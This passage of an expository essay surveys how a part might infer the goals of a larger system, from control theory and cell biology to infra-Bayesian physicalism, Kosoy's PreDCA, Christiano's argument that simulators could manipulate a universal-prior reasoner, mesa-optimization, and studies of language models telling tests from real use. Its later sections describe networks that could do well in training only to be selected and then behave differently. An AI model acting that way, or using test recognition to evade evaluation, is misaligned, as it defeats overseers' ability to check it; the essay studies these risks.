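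The tester also has to describe the quantity correctly. In one demonstration of Powers's theory on the website Mind Readings, the user keeps the "size" of a figure constant. This could mean its area or its perimeter, and the two produce differently shaped graphs of the user's responses. In *Living Control Systems* (1989), a collection of his papers, Powers compared two descriptions of what rats were controlling in an experiment by Thom Verhave. One rat had to press a lever eight times within a set interval to avoid a shock. A model in which the rat controlled the probability of a shock in each interval predicted its pressing rate to within about 1 press a minute, while one in which it controlled the number of shocks per minute was off by about 3.2. Powers preferred the first model, although he had to assume how irregular the presses were because nobody had recorded it.

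### Walls, marbles and colleagues

Some things resist disturbance without having a goal. A marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a push, and thick stone walls can keep a room warm for hours with no heating. If the clerk forgot the walls when she predicted a drop of 6.2 degrees, she would mistake their stored heat for opposition. Powers's formula depends on the prediction in its numerator, which a part that knows little physics will often get wrong.

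The clerk can test for a heating system by leaving the window open for a week, since walls only delay the cooling, while a heating system can hold the temperature steady. A longer test would not distinguish a marble from a control system, because the marble always rolls back, but Powers added a check that does. A system has to sense a quantity to control it, so blocking its sensor should end the control, whereas a marble has no sensor to block. When Powers used a strip of cardboard to cover the bar that a subject was holding steady, the bar began to wander, while covering the other bars made no difference. The clerk could similarly wrap a warm cloth around the thermostat and see whether the room goes cold, unless the thermostat is on the far side of the wall, where she cannot reach it.

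Even if she does find real control, it may not belong to the firm. A colleague across the corridor may dislike the cold and turn up the radiator whenever he feels a draught. *Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple experiment in which one person opposed another. Two people each held a pen in one loop of a knotted rubber band. One moved his pen about, and the other had secret instructions to keep the knot over a dot. If the first man had treated the knot's steadiness as the goal of some larger system, he would have mistaken the other person's goal for the system's.

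None of the 102 volunteers who watched a video of the task worked out the instruction, and some thought the man was drawing a picture, such as two kangaroos boxing. In an online group who had not seen the demonstration before, 13 per cent were right. Asking viewers to watch the knot made no measurable difference. Of those viewers, 5 out of 40 were right, compared with 4 out of 39 asked to watch the pen. The movements that caught the viewers' attention were side effects of a goal they had not thought of.

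Two neighbours can even produce the appearance of a goal that neither of them has. Suppose one colleague wants the room at 24 degrees and another wants it at 18, and each adjusts the heating in proportion to how far the temperature *T* is from what he wants. If they respond with equal strength *k*, their combined effect is

$$k(24 - T) + k(18 - T) = 2k(21 - T)$$

which is exactly what a single controller with a target of 21 degrees and twice the strength would do. The clerk's test would find a firm preference for 21. By the definition of a goal as whatever explains and predicts behaviour well, the pair does have that goal, although nobody in the building wants it. She could discover the arrangement by repeating the test when one colleague is on holiday, because the target would then move to 18 or 24.

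### What happens to the part's work

A component of a computer program seldom receives rewards, but other components call it and use its results. Suppose a robot has to grip one object as a step toward moving another, and its planning routine always returns the steps "turn on the radio, then grip the object". Turning on the radio doesn't help the robot grip the object, so the planning routine seems to work poorly.

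Whether a planner's extra step of turning on a radio is wasteful depends on the rest of the program. If a higher-level routine tries to minimize steps, the extra step is wasteful. If another routine needs the radio on, the step is useful, even though the planner's own instructions don't mention that need. Someone may also have inspected the planner, noticed the quirk and left it in on purpose. So a part that finds a seemingly pointless habit in itself can't conclude that the habit serves no purpose.

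The best evidence about the planner's job is in the routine that calls it, which keeps running plans until the robot has gripped the object and then stops. This suggests that the plans are for gripping the object. Someone who can read the whole program can work upwards in this way from the job of each component to an estimate of the goal of the whole. Routines that assess other routines are especially informative because their criteria define what counts as success. A variable labelled "goal" is also a clue, but only if its value tracks what its name refers to.

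Armstrong and Mindermann raised the problem that any goal fits a system's behaviour if the system's planning is strange enough. Reading the system's structure reduces this problem but still requires assumptions, such as that a loop that ends when the object is in the gripper was put there to get it into the gripper. Even with these assumptions, several goals may remain possible.

The planner has much less information than someone reading the program. It might notice only that calls stop arriving once a plan has worked. Similarly, the clerk can learn what her supervisor does with her forms but not what the supervisor's superiors want. She may also mistake the preferences of one component, such as her supervisor, for the firm's. A supervisor who wants a quiet afternoon will reward clerks who report fewer problems, even if this would lose the firm money.

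### Cells and the shape of a body

Levin's main examples of parts that serve a goal they don't represent are the cells of a developing body. In one experiment described in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, a salamander's tail grafted onto its flank slowly turns into a limb. Another involves the tubules of a developing kidney, which are normally about ten cells around. When experimenters make the cells far larger, a single cell bends around on itself to form a tubule of the same diameter.

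Other experiments show how closely cells coordinate. Interfering with certain early signals in an embryo randomises which side develops as left and which as right, but the outcome is the same for all the cells in a region. In frogs whose pigment cells sometimes turn cancerous, either all of an animal's pigment cells convert or none do. Researchers have produced this change in genetically normal tadpoles just by altering the voltage across the membranes of one group of cells. Making the voltage inside cells more negative has also prevented tumours that human cancer genes would otherwise cause.

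Levin interprets these tissues as pursuing anatomical goals. Cells share electrical and chemical signals through gap junctions, small channels that connect the interiors of neighbouring cells. A cell in the middle of a tissue therefore receives information about distant events, and connected cells respond to much the same data. Each cell acts to reduce stress, by which Levin means the difference between current and preferred conditions. His *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* describes the larger system as reshaping the options open to its parts, so that each can do what is easiest locally while the whole reaches a complicated result. No cell needs to represent a face, because the arrangement of a face, like the length of a limb, doesn't exist at the scale of a single cell.

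On this account, a cell is in much the same position as the node. If it can distinguish eight levels of stress, each reading carries at most three bits, which is enough to show that something is wrong but far too little to describe a face. A long series of readings could carry more, but only if the cell could store and compare them.

Many biologists object to talk of goals in cells. Levin acknowledges that some critics consider it a category mistake to describe organisms without brains in mental terms. Others follow Morgan's Canon, the rule that scientists should explain behaviour by the simplest capacities that will do, or think a proper explanation should be in terms of chemistry. Levin replies that these are prior commitments, and that we should judge a description by whether it leads to new experiments and better control.

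Levin's critics have a good case on the cancer experiments. His theory correctly predicted that electrical communication would matter, but the claim that voltage helps to regulate which genes are active predicts the same thing without invoking goals. The left-right experiments are similarly weak evidence because they show that cells coordinate with one another, but not that the tissue prefers one outcome. The pigment cells even coordinate on a change that harms the frog.

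The kidney tubules are better evidence for Levin because the tissue reaches the same diameter by a different route, as his test for a goal requires. A critic can still answer that development works like the marble in its bowl, with many starting points leading to one stable form. Levin allows that one can model goals as stable states of this kind, so the disagreement is partly about whether the word "goal" adds anything to the description. It does if it helps biologists predict how a tissue will respond to a new kind of injury.

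A cell could not use Powers's test to find out whether its tissue has an anatomical goal. If the cell changed its own voltage, current through the gap junctions would pull it back towards its neighbours' voltage whether or not the tissue had such a goal. A more useful experiment would be to move an eye out of place and see whether it returned, but a cell can neither move an eye nor sense the eye's position.

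## Can an agent locate itself in its world-model and infer what its makers want?

Suppose the clerk gets a film, shot from above, of everything that has ever happened in the firm's building. She can watch a thousand people at their desks and follow every form from the post room to the archive. But nothing on the film identifies her. Until she works out which person she is, she can't use the film to predict the next form that will come through her slot.

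Physics leaves the same gap because its laws describe the world from no particular viewpoint. A complete physical model would include the agent's body without marking which process is the agent. Naturalised induction is the problem of learning a world-model that includes the learner. It is separate from the grain-of-truth problem, because an agent can give positive probability to the right universe and still not know where it is in that universe.

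According to MIRI, AIXI treats its environment as if there were a slot in it for the agent. An embedded agent might instead keep what it knows about itself from introspection, a hypothesis about the universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the two. MIRI is not sure this is the right structure, since babies don't seem to learn that way.

### The price of a bridge rule

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, call the connection between an agent and the physical world a bridge rule. It has to translate physical states into the agent's observations, such as a camera's pixel values, and the agent's actions into physical events. Filan (2022) interviewed Kosoy about the theory in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

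AIXI's hypotheses are programs that output observations, so any hypothesis that starts from physics must also contain a bridge rule. The prior halves the hypothesis's weight for each bit in that rule. It takes ten bits to pick one figure out of 1,024 on the film, and many more to pick one computer out of a universe and specify how its sensors work. Kosoy and Appel think the rule is probably longer than the laws of physics.

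One reply is that a learner incurs this penalty only once. With the universal prior, it makes only about a thousand bits' worth of bad predictions before it catches up with any predictor a thousand bits long. Kosoy and Appel answer that the penalty is larger for practical learners. For one standard method, the known bound on learning time grows with the square of the number of bits, so a description ten times as long could take a hundred times as long to learn. A learner that has to guess a password does even worse, as with the combination locks.

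Bridge rules also give too much importance to the observer. Suppose someone throws a towel over the agent's camera for the first time. "All the pixels are black" is a short description, so the hypothesis that the whole world changes at that moment may be only ten bits longer than the hypothesis that nothing much happens. The prior then gives it about a thousandth of the weight of the simpler hypothesis, and no past observation counts against it. There are many hypotheses of this kind, so the agent would be seriously unsure whether covering its camera changes how the world works. Writing the same exception into the laws of physics would take far more bits, because it would require defining the camera in terms of particles.

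A dualistic agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it cannot use that existence as evidence. People accept the theory of evolution partly because it explains how they came to exist, and they use the theory to predict that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. An agent trying to infer what made it needs a world-model in which it might not have existed.

### Looking for one program inside another

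The clerk could search the film for a figure who behaves exactly as she would. We can make this idea precise if the agent and its world-model are both programs. Let *A* be the agent and *M* the model, each a machine with a finite set of internal states that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A step *a* consists of reading a symbol, writing one and moving along the tape. *M* contains *A* if we can pair the states of *A* with states of *M* so that, for every pair (*p*, *q*),

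$$p \xrightarrow{a} p' \;\Rightarrow\; q \xrightarrow{a} q' \quad \text{for some } q' \text{ paired with } p'$$

and every starting state of *A* has a partner. In other words, *M* can copy each step that *A* takes.

Fast algorithms can find such a pairing, but it requires *M* to run *A* from beginning to end without doing anything else. Everybody else in the building would freeze while the clerk was thinking, and *M* could not represent a filing cabinet falling on her halfway through a decision. A looser definition lets *M* take other steps between those of *A*, so the rest of the world can keep moving and can also stop *A* permanently.

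Even the looser definition depends on how *A* is written, so a program in the model that does the same job by different steps doesn't match. One could accept any program that computes the same function as *A*, but no procedure can decide in general whether two programs compute the same function. The clerk might also find two matching figures on the film, and she could not tell which one she was until they received different forms.

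### Planning with sets of probabilities

A world-model also has to fit inside the agent. Kosoy and Alex Appel had already developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to act in a world that one cannot fully describe. AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, introduces it as a change to Bayesian decision theory for situations where the true environment is not one the agent can consider, or where the environment simulates what the agent will do later and treats it better or worse now based on the result.

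An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over observations. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of such distributions, with no probabilities for which one is right. Economists call this kind of ignorance Knightian uncertainty. Suppose every second form the clerk receives is blank, and the forms in between depend on something far too complicated for her to model. She can adopt the hypothesis "every second form is blank" and leave the rest open. The corresponding set contains every distribution that fits this pattern, including the true one, which she could never write down.

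The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case. If *H* is the set and *U* the utility function,

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\mu \in H}\; E_\mu[\,U \mid \pi\,]$$

Suppose the clerk can bet a dollar at even odds that the next form will be blank. Under this rule she bets on every second form and skips the others, so she is certain to win 50 dollars over a hundred forms. Betting on the others might win her more, but in the worst case she would lose all of those bets.

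Planning for the worst case need not paralyse the agent, even though almost any action could lead to disaster, because the agent considers only the distributions in *H* and can weigh several such sets against each other with ordinary probabilities. The approach also has some learning guarantees. Kosoy's master's thesis bounds a learner's regret in an infra-Bayesian version of a standard problem, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. She thinks these bounds strengthen the case that the approach is viable.

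Kosoy argues that any agent inside the universe needs such a theory, because it cannot have a full description of something larger than itself. The argument is too strong as stated, since an agent might store the right laws of physics and be uncertain only about their consequences.

### Which computations is the world running?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism covers this second kind of uncertainty by combining beliefs about physics with beliefs about calculations. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions over pairs (*y*, *x*), where *x* is a physical state of the universe and *y* is a table that gives an output for every program. Some tables are mathematically false, such as one in which a program that adds 2 and 2 returns 5. An agent that has not finished all its calculations cannot rule out every false table.

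Such a hypothesis also contains information about which programs the physical world is running. Roughly, the world is running a program if a different output would have meant a different physical state. Suppose a machine in the corridor works out whether a distant digit of π is even, and turns on a green lamp if it is. The clerk doesn't know the digit, but she sees the lamp is on. If the digit were odd, the lamp would be off, so the physical state depends on the program's output, and the program is running. If the lamp is a decoration that is always on, it would look the same whether the digit was even or odd, so she has no reason to think anybody has computed the digit.

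Kosoy and Appel turn this into a mathematical operation called the bridge transform. To each pair it adds a set α, which contains the true table *y* and other tables that the physical world does not distinguish from it. In the simplest case, where no probabilities are involved, α can accompany the physical state *x* only if

$$\alpha \subseteq \{\, y' : \text{the hypothesis allows } (y', x) \,\}$$

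The world is definitely running a program if all the tables in α give the same output for it. When the working lamp is on, the digit is even in every table in α. With the decorative lamp, α can include some tables where the digit is even and others where it is odd.

The lamp may also be unreliable. Suppose it comes on with probability 0.9 if the digit is even and 0.2 if it is odd. Then, whatever the digit, it is on with probability at least 0.2 and off with probability at least 0.1. These minimums add up to 0.3, which Kosoy and Appel proved is the highest probability the clerk has to allow for the program not running.

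The operation would not work with ordinary probabilities. If the agent is already sure that a program computing 2 + 2 outputs 4, no other output is possible under its hypothesis, so the test counts the program as running everywhere. Kosoy says this happens to more or less every program with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses.

An agent can now locate itself by asking where the world runs the agent's program. Let *G*(*h*) be the calculation of what the agent does after a history *h*. If the world runs *G* on *h* and on every earlier part of *h*, it contains an instance of the agent with those experiences. A hypothesis about the world then needs no bridge rule, and it may contain one copy of the agent, several or none. A theory that makes the agent's existence likely, such as the theory of evolution, therefore has more influence on the agent's choices, as it should. The towel over the camera also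 stops mattering, because a law of physics with an exception for one covered camera would be very long.

To do this, the agent has to know its own source code. Kleene's theorem guarantees that a program can have its own text, but neither the clerk nor a cell has such a text to search for. Nobody knows how much computation the bridge transform takes in realistic cases. Kosoy and Appel have not proved that a physicalist agent learns faster than a dualistic one, though the possibility of faster learning was one of their reasons for developing the theory. They did prove that the two make the same evaluations when a real boundary separates agent from environment and nothing else in the world simulates the agent.

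Few people can check the theory. Several readers who wanted to understand it commented under the article that they could not follow the notation.

### Why extra computation can never be bad

The monotonicity principle is the most awkward consequence of infra-Bayesian physicalism. An agent can use the bridge transform to establish that the world is running a program, but never that it isn't, because some unnoticed detail of the world might depend on that program. An agent that plans for the worst case must account for this possibility.

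Suppose an agent assigns a loss of 0 to an empty world and a loss of 10 to a world containing a computation that amounts to suffering. It can never rule out hidden suffering in a world that looks empty, so in practice it must assign that world a loss of 10 too. The agent therefore behaves as if additional computation never made anything worse.

Kosoy gives the example of an agent that cares only about the experience of being in a red room and that of being in a green one. Its loss *L* has to satisfy

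$$L(\text{neither}) \ge L(\text{red only}) \ge L(\text{both}), \qquad L(\text{neither}) \ge L(\text{green only}) \ge L(\text{both})$$

The agent cannot prefer an empty world to one in which it is in the red room, however unpleasant that room is. A selfish agent of this kind must consider death the worst possible outcome, and it can never object to the creation of another copy of itself.

Most people can imagine a life worse than none, which conflicts with the principle. Kosoy and Appel offer four possible explanations. The one they find most plausible is that people are not perfect physicalists, since our ancestors had no need to be. Another is that the formalism is wrong, though the simplest repair would conflict with the idea that a more detailed view of the world can reveal more computations. A third is that nobody can be certain death is the end, so a preference for death reflects beliefs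 about what might follow it. The fourth is that we should accept the principle despite our intuition.

About a year later, Kosoy still called this the strongest objection to the theory, and said every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. She has since added a note to the article saying there seem to be interesting ways to avoid the principle.

### Working out what the makers wanted

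In 2022 Kosoy proposed a way for an AI to use this theory to find its makers and help them. She called it Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, or PreDCA. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would do three things:

1. Find its precursors. An agent is a precursor if it could have followed some policy under which the AI would never have existed.
2. Decide which of the precursors are the people it should assist.
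3. Infer their utility functions from their behaviour before the AI existed, and choose the policy that serves those functions best.

Because only past behaviour counts, the AI gains nothing by changing what its makers want.

The third step needs a rule for goal inference. Let *G*\* be the policy that the precursor actually follows, ξ a way of picking policies at random, and *K*(*U*) the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the utility function *U*. Then

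$$P(U) \;\propto\; \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\,[\,U(\pi) \ge U(G^*)\,]}$$

The top of the fraction favours simple goals. The bottom is the chance that a random policy would do at least as well as the real one, so the rule also favours goals that the precursor achieves unusually well.

For example, suppose a programmer chooses between a red fruit and a green one ten times, and always takes the red. There are 1,024 possible series of choices, and suppose ξ makes them all equally likely. With invented lengths for the goals, the weights are as follows:

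| Goal | Length in bits | Random policies that do as well | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat red fruit | 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 32 |
| Make exactly these ten choices | 15 | 1 in 1,024 | 1/32 |
| Eat green fruit | 5 | all | 1/32 |
| No preference | 2 | all | 1/4 |

Among these four, "eat red fruit" gets about 99 per cent of the probability. The rule rejects "eat green fruit" because it assumes that agents usually do well by their own standards. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, nobody can learn this kind of assumption from behaviour alone.

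The rule can go wrong when the record is long and includes mistakes. Suppose the programmer makes a thousand choices and takes the red fruit 900 times. About one in 2⁵³⁵ random series of choices contains at least that many red fruits, but only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ matches hers exactly. If a full description of how she chooses, mistakes included, takes fewer than 470 bits, the goal "do exactly what this programmer does" gets more weight than "eat red fruit". The same could happen with a real person who makes more choices in her life than the number of bits needed to describe her brain.

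Kosoy and Appel suggested making shorter policies more likely in the random draw, which removes the advantage. If a 400-bit program describes the programmer's behaviour, a random draw produces that behaviour with probability at least about 2⁻⁴⁰⁰. The goal of copying her also takes about 400 bits to describe, so the two numbers roughly cancel and the goal's weight can't rise much above 1.

But then the rule gives little credit for skill to anything with a short program. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) uses a related measure of how much a system behaves like an agent. A commenter pointed out that a short program that searches an enormous number of policies for the best one would be extremely capable but could still score low. Kosoy agreed. She regards the version without limits on computation as a toy model and thinks a realistic measure has to account for computing time.

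In the same article, Kosoy conjectured that behaviour with a high enough score would essentially determine the utility function behind it. One reader noted that if the agent never takes some action, changing the utility of everything that would follow that action leaves the agent's policy as good as before. Kosoy conceded that the conjecture was false as stated and suggested ways to fix it. The clerk, similarly, could not distinguish firms that differed only in how they would respond to something she never did.

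### Who counts as a maker?

The definition of a precursor includes far too many agents. It covers the programmer, but also a cat that could have chewed through the power cable and any aliens who could have invaded the Earth in time. Kosoy would narrow the list by looking for the precursor whose actions affect the AI's inputs soonest, and whose observations in turn carry the most information about what the AI does. A rough model of the human brain would help exclude cats. One of her main concerns is the lack of a concrete plan for a classifier that narrows the list this way. Another is that the definition of a precursor may have serious conceptual holes.

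Asking what would have happened if the programmer had not built the AI also raises a technical problem. If a hypothesis already implies that she built it, supposing that she didn't contradicts the hypothesis and leaves no probability distributions in the set. To avoid this, Kosoy proposes using slightly vaguer hypotheses that leave the programmer's decision open.

Even if this works, an agent's makers can differ from the larger system it belongs to. The clerk's precursors include her parents, who may never have heard of the firm. A cell's precursors include the parents of the animal it belongs to, but not the body it is helping to build. PreDCA could reveal the larger system's goals only if that system was itself an agent that could have prevented the part from existing.

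An AI that followed the monotonicity principle could misjudge what its users want, because under the principle an additional world can never count as a loss, however bad it is. Kosoy and Appel expect this to cause harm mainly when the AI has to choose between destroying everything and something even worse, and they think something must already have gone badly wrong if those are the only options. But they also describe an AI that can create disconnected worlds and might try to satisfy two users, Alice and Bob, by making one for each. Alice's world might contain things that Bob considers atrocities.

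Kosoy renamed the proposal Physicalist Superimitation in 2023, and later work uses the name computational superimitation. In a more recent idea about learning in this framework, the agent has to learn facts about computations rather than the physical universe in general, since an agent that explores may make a fatal mistake. The agent can learn these facts in the limit if running a computation has no side effects that matter.

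No practical algorithm exists for any version of the proposal. *K*(*U*) is uncomputable, and to carry out the other steps exactly, the agent would have to compare huge numbers of policies in every universe it considered. Kosoy hopes people will eventually use the theory to build a superintelligent AI, but only after researchers have developed the theory much further and tested its assumptions mathematically and on small systems. Even then, she would wait for stronger evidence unless other developers were about to build an unsafe AI and refused to pause.

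### Simulators in the universal prior

Paul Christiano, one of the three inventors of reflective oracles, argued in 2016 that simulators could manipulate a reasoner who used the universal prior. They would not even have to exist, except as part of one of the reasoner's hypotheses. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some very short programs compute whole universes. In some of these universes, intelligent life evolves and gains control of vast resources.
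2. Some of the inhabitants realise that reasoners elsewhere may use the universal prior to make important decisions. They also realise that "run this universe and read the symbols at a certain place" is one of the programs in that prior.
3. They choose a place that is easy to describe. There they write an accurate record of what one of these reasoners observes, which they obtain by simulating its world.
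4. The reasoner finds that this program predicts its observations perfectly. If the program is shorter than the true hypothesis, it gets most of the probability.
5. At a moment that matters, the inhabitants write something false, chosen so that the reasoner's response will serve their own ends.

Such a roundabout program could be shorter than the true hypothesis, which has to specify the laws of our universe and a bridge rule that picks out the reasoner's sensors from everything else in that universe. The inhabitants' program has to specify their laws, the place where they write, and which reasoner they are writing for. But they can make the place easy to describe, and they need to consider only reasoners whose decisions are important.

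Suppose the true hypothesis takes 500 bits for the laws and 1,000 for the bridge rule, while the inhabitants' program takes 1,000 bits in total. The prior then favours the simulation by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. No observation can reduce this factor before the fifth step, because until then both hypotheses make the same predictions.

Kosoy and Appel tell the same story about two AIs. Kappa is real and reasons dualistically, while Mu lives in a hypothetical universe and simulates Kappa's surroundings. Kappa has to take seriously the hypothesis that it is inside Mu's simulation, and Mu can arrange for that hypothesis to be the simpler one. Like the clerk, Kappa then has to judge whether it belongs to something larger and what that larger thing wants.

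But Kappa has much less evidence than the clerk. Mu's simulation is accurate until the moment of betrayal, so Kappa's observations contain no trace of Mu's aims. Wolpert's perfect simulation also contains no trace of its owners' reasons, although Mu plans to intervene eventually. Kappa would have to work out from first principles which universes are simple, what kinds of minds evolve in them and what those minds would want from someone like Kappa. Kosoy and Appel call this subject metacosmology.

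This helps protect a bounded reasoner. With unlimited computing power, AIXI could calculate exactly what Mu's program would output next. A bounded reasoner has to guess, and if it has only a vague idea of Mu's aims, Mu has little influence over what it does.

Another objection is that Mu's program is extremely slow. It has to compute the history of one universe up to the point where intelligent life simulates another, so a prior that penalised slow programs would give it less weight. But a program that derives the reasoner's observations from the physics of our own universe is slow too, and the inhabitants of the other universe might even have found a quicker method than simulating our physics in full. Which program gets more weight depends on the size of the penalty and on running times that nobody can estimate.

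Nobody knows the lengths of the programs either. The 500-bit advantage is an invented figure, and the real one could favour the true hypothesis. The inhabitants of different universes might also want incompatible things, in which case their efforts would partly cancel out. I. J. Good's complaint about logical omniscience applies here too, because a bounded reasoner never sees the complete list of short programs. The argument shows that the universal prior could be dangerous in this way, but not how likely that is.

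The inequality for a prior with a grain of truth limits how many confident false predictions can mislead the reasoner, because a simulation that makes one loses nearly all its weight. But a 500-bit disadvantage makes that limit high, and a single such prediction is enough to do damage if it leads to an action that the reasoner cannot undo.

Kosoy and Appel respond by removing the bridge rules that give Mu its advantage. A physicalist agent might still consider the simulation somewhat more likely than the truth, say 70 per cent to 30. It could then protect itself by refusing to take any irreversible action unless the action was favourable under every plausible hypothesis. A dualistic agent cannot use this method if the truth is 500 bits behind, because it would have to check every hypothesis at least as probable as the truth, and there could be up to about 2⁵⁰⁰ of them.

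Kosoy also conjectures that an AI and its user would come to agree about whether they are in a simulation if they share a world and can each observe what the other observes. A simulation detailed enough to fool the AI indefinitely would have to contain the user, so the user should find it as plausible as the AI does. Nobody has proved this. One objection is that the problem might come from shortcuts in how the AI updates its beliefs rather than from any complete hypothesis. Kosoy replies that the AI should use only a method that provably, or at least conjecturally, converges on the truth.

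PreDCA contains a more direct defence. If Kappa is in Mu's simulation, then Mu is one of Kappa's precursors, because Mu could have chosen not to run the simulation. The AI would therefore discard any hypothesis in which it had a precursor that was clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. This protects it from imaginary simulators, but it also means that if an alien civilisation really were simulating the AI, the AI could never find out, whatever evidence it saw.

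## Do trained neural networks recognise the process that trains and tests them?

Researchers can question entire neural networks about their situation, whereas Levin could only imagine what a node in one might find out. A large language model is a network that engineers train to predict text and then to give answers that people or scoring programs rate highly. The process that trains and tests the model is the larger system it belongs to. Unlike the simulators in the universal prior, this process certainly exists, so an experimenter can check whether the model's answers about it are correct.

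### Parts that pursue something else

Demski and Garrabrant consider this relationship from the whole agent's point of view. An agent that builds houses might assign the stairs to one part of itself, but if that part optimises only the stairs, the house may turn out worse. Giving the part the full goal would not help, because it would then have to be a second house-builder. The agent needs a shorter instruction that still refers to the house. But a part told to do a job may find it easier to convince the rest of the agent that the job is done than to do it.

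The problem is harder when nobody designs the parts. Engineers find it easier to search a huge range of possible programs for one that translates well than to write one, and training a neural network is such a search. A powerful enough search might find a program that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective nobody chose.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the base objective, by which training selects a network, from the mesa-objective, by which the trained network selects its own actions. A network has a mesa-objective only if it searches internally for actions that score well. Many networks may not do this, just as a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so.

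Suppose engineers reward a network for reaching doors, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. A network that pursues doors and a network that pursues red things earn the same rewards, so training cannot distinguish them, but they will behave differently in a maze with blue doors and red furniture. Likewise, a network that tried to infer the engineers' goal from these rewards could not tell whether they wanted it to reach doors or red things.

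Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an analogy for training. Evolution selects organisms for reproductive success, but it has produced people who want other things and sometimes decide not to have children. Demski and Garrabrant add that some organisms have come to understand evolution and sometimes even manipulate it. They suggest that a trained network might similarly become aware of the process that trains it. It might then do well in training only so that it is selected, and behave differently afterwards.

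Testing alone cannot rule this out. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a program that must never output 0, and a tester who cannot understand its code. Some programs of the same length do eventually output 0, and the tester can be certain that hers is safe only after watching it for at least as long as the slowest of them takes. That time grows with program length faster than any computable function. Moore's experimenter had the same difficulty with her black box, but here the larger system is testing one of its own parts.

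### The claim that a network cannot represent its own training

Fields and colleagues apply their theorem about self-representation to a network that learns from examples with correct answers. In their description, a switch alternates the network between two modes. In the first, the units process an example while the connection strengths stay fixed. In the second, the connection strengths change in response to the supervisor's correction while the units stay fixed. They conclude that no neural network can represent to itself which mode it is in, although an outside observer may be able to tell from its outputs. They argue that sending the switch's signal to the network would make no difference, because the signal would be constant within each mode.

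This is plausible if "training mode" means only the moments when the connections change, because the units process nothing then. But engineers normally use "training" for a whole period of weeks or months in which the network also processes enormous numbers of examples. A network needs only one informative signal to distinguish those examples from later ones. If engineers gave it an input that was 1 throughout training and 0 afterwards, a single unit could copy that input. Copying it wouldn't require the network to know its own complete rule, which the theorem rules out.

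The theorem therefore leaves open whether real networks pick up signs of training, and only experiments can answer that.

### Telling tests from real use

Most of the experiments are about testing rather than training. Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The highest score was 0.83 across all transcripts and 0.95 on those in which a model used software tools to do a task.

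Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Because a question that works well on one model can fail on another, they chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model from each of three companies scored higher than that company's older ones. These scores are not directly comparable with the 2025 scores because the transcripts and questions were different.

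Some of this success may come from recognising writing style. Several models wrote the answers in the real conversations, and which model wrote them explained about 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. All the models judging the transcripts rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. AUROC also measures only ranking, so a model can score well while classing far too many real conversations as tests. In a side experiment with two questions, about half of the models' answers classed real work as a test.

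These models also read finished transcripts and were then asked a direct question. The clerk would be in a similar position if someone handed her another clerk's in-tray and asked whether the forms were genuine. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice without prompting. This assumes the models answer honestly, which the researchers say nobody has tested.

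Models sometimes mention, without being asked, that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of the runs of certain experiments. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. The model may have got better at recognising tests, or it may only have become more likely to mention them.

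Two reports that Anthropic published in 2026 contain the evidence closest to the claim of Fields and colleagues. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, quote the June report as stating that recent models "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions". They quote the September report as stating that the model showed awareness of a grader in most long coding tasks at the start of one stage of training. If these reports are right, some networks can tell training from use in the ordinary sense of those words. But "distributions" refers to the kinds of task in each period. The clerk could recognise practice forms by their unusually neat handwriting without noticing how the practice was changing her.

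### Distinctions that models rarely mention

A model might also represent the difference between a test and real use without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this in six models whose internal values, or activations, are open to inspection. They reused 16 pairs of short prompts from a 2025 study by Tim Tian Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt described the model's conversation partner as a real user and the other as an AI evaluator. They used the average difference between a model's activations on the two kinds of prompt as a direction to measure along.

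They then used this direction to sort new prompts, some from real conversations and some from an honesty test. Every model had at least one layer where the AUROC was above 0.7, though in some other layers the direction did worse than chance. But at most 6.1 per cent of each model's answers to the honesty test contained any sign that the model recognised it as a test, and the direction hardly predicted which answers these were. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the evaluator side, the models they tried this on mentioned tests more often.

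In the Olmo models, whose developers have published versions from every stage of training, the direction already separated the prompts when the model had only been trained to predict text, and later training strengthened the separation. This suggests that the model learned at least part of the distinction from predicting text. It doesn't show that the early model recognised that it was being tested, because test questions also look different from casual conversation.

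### Detecting changes to one's own activations

An experimenter needs to know a model's internal state to check whether the model can report on it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore added a known concept to the model's activations. To represent the concept, he recorded the model's activations when it read a request about a word such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the difference to its activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

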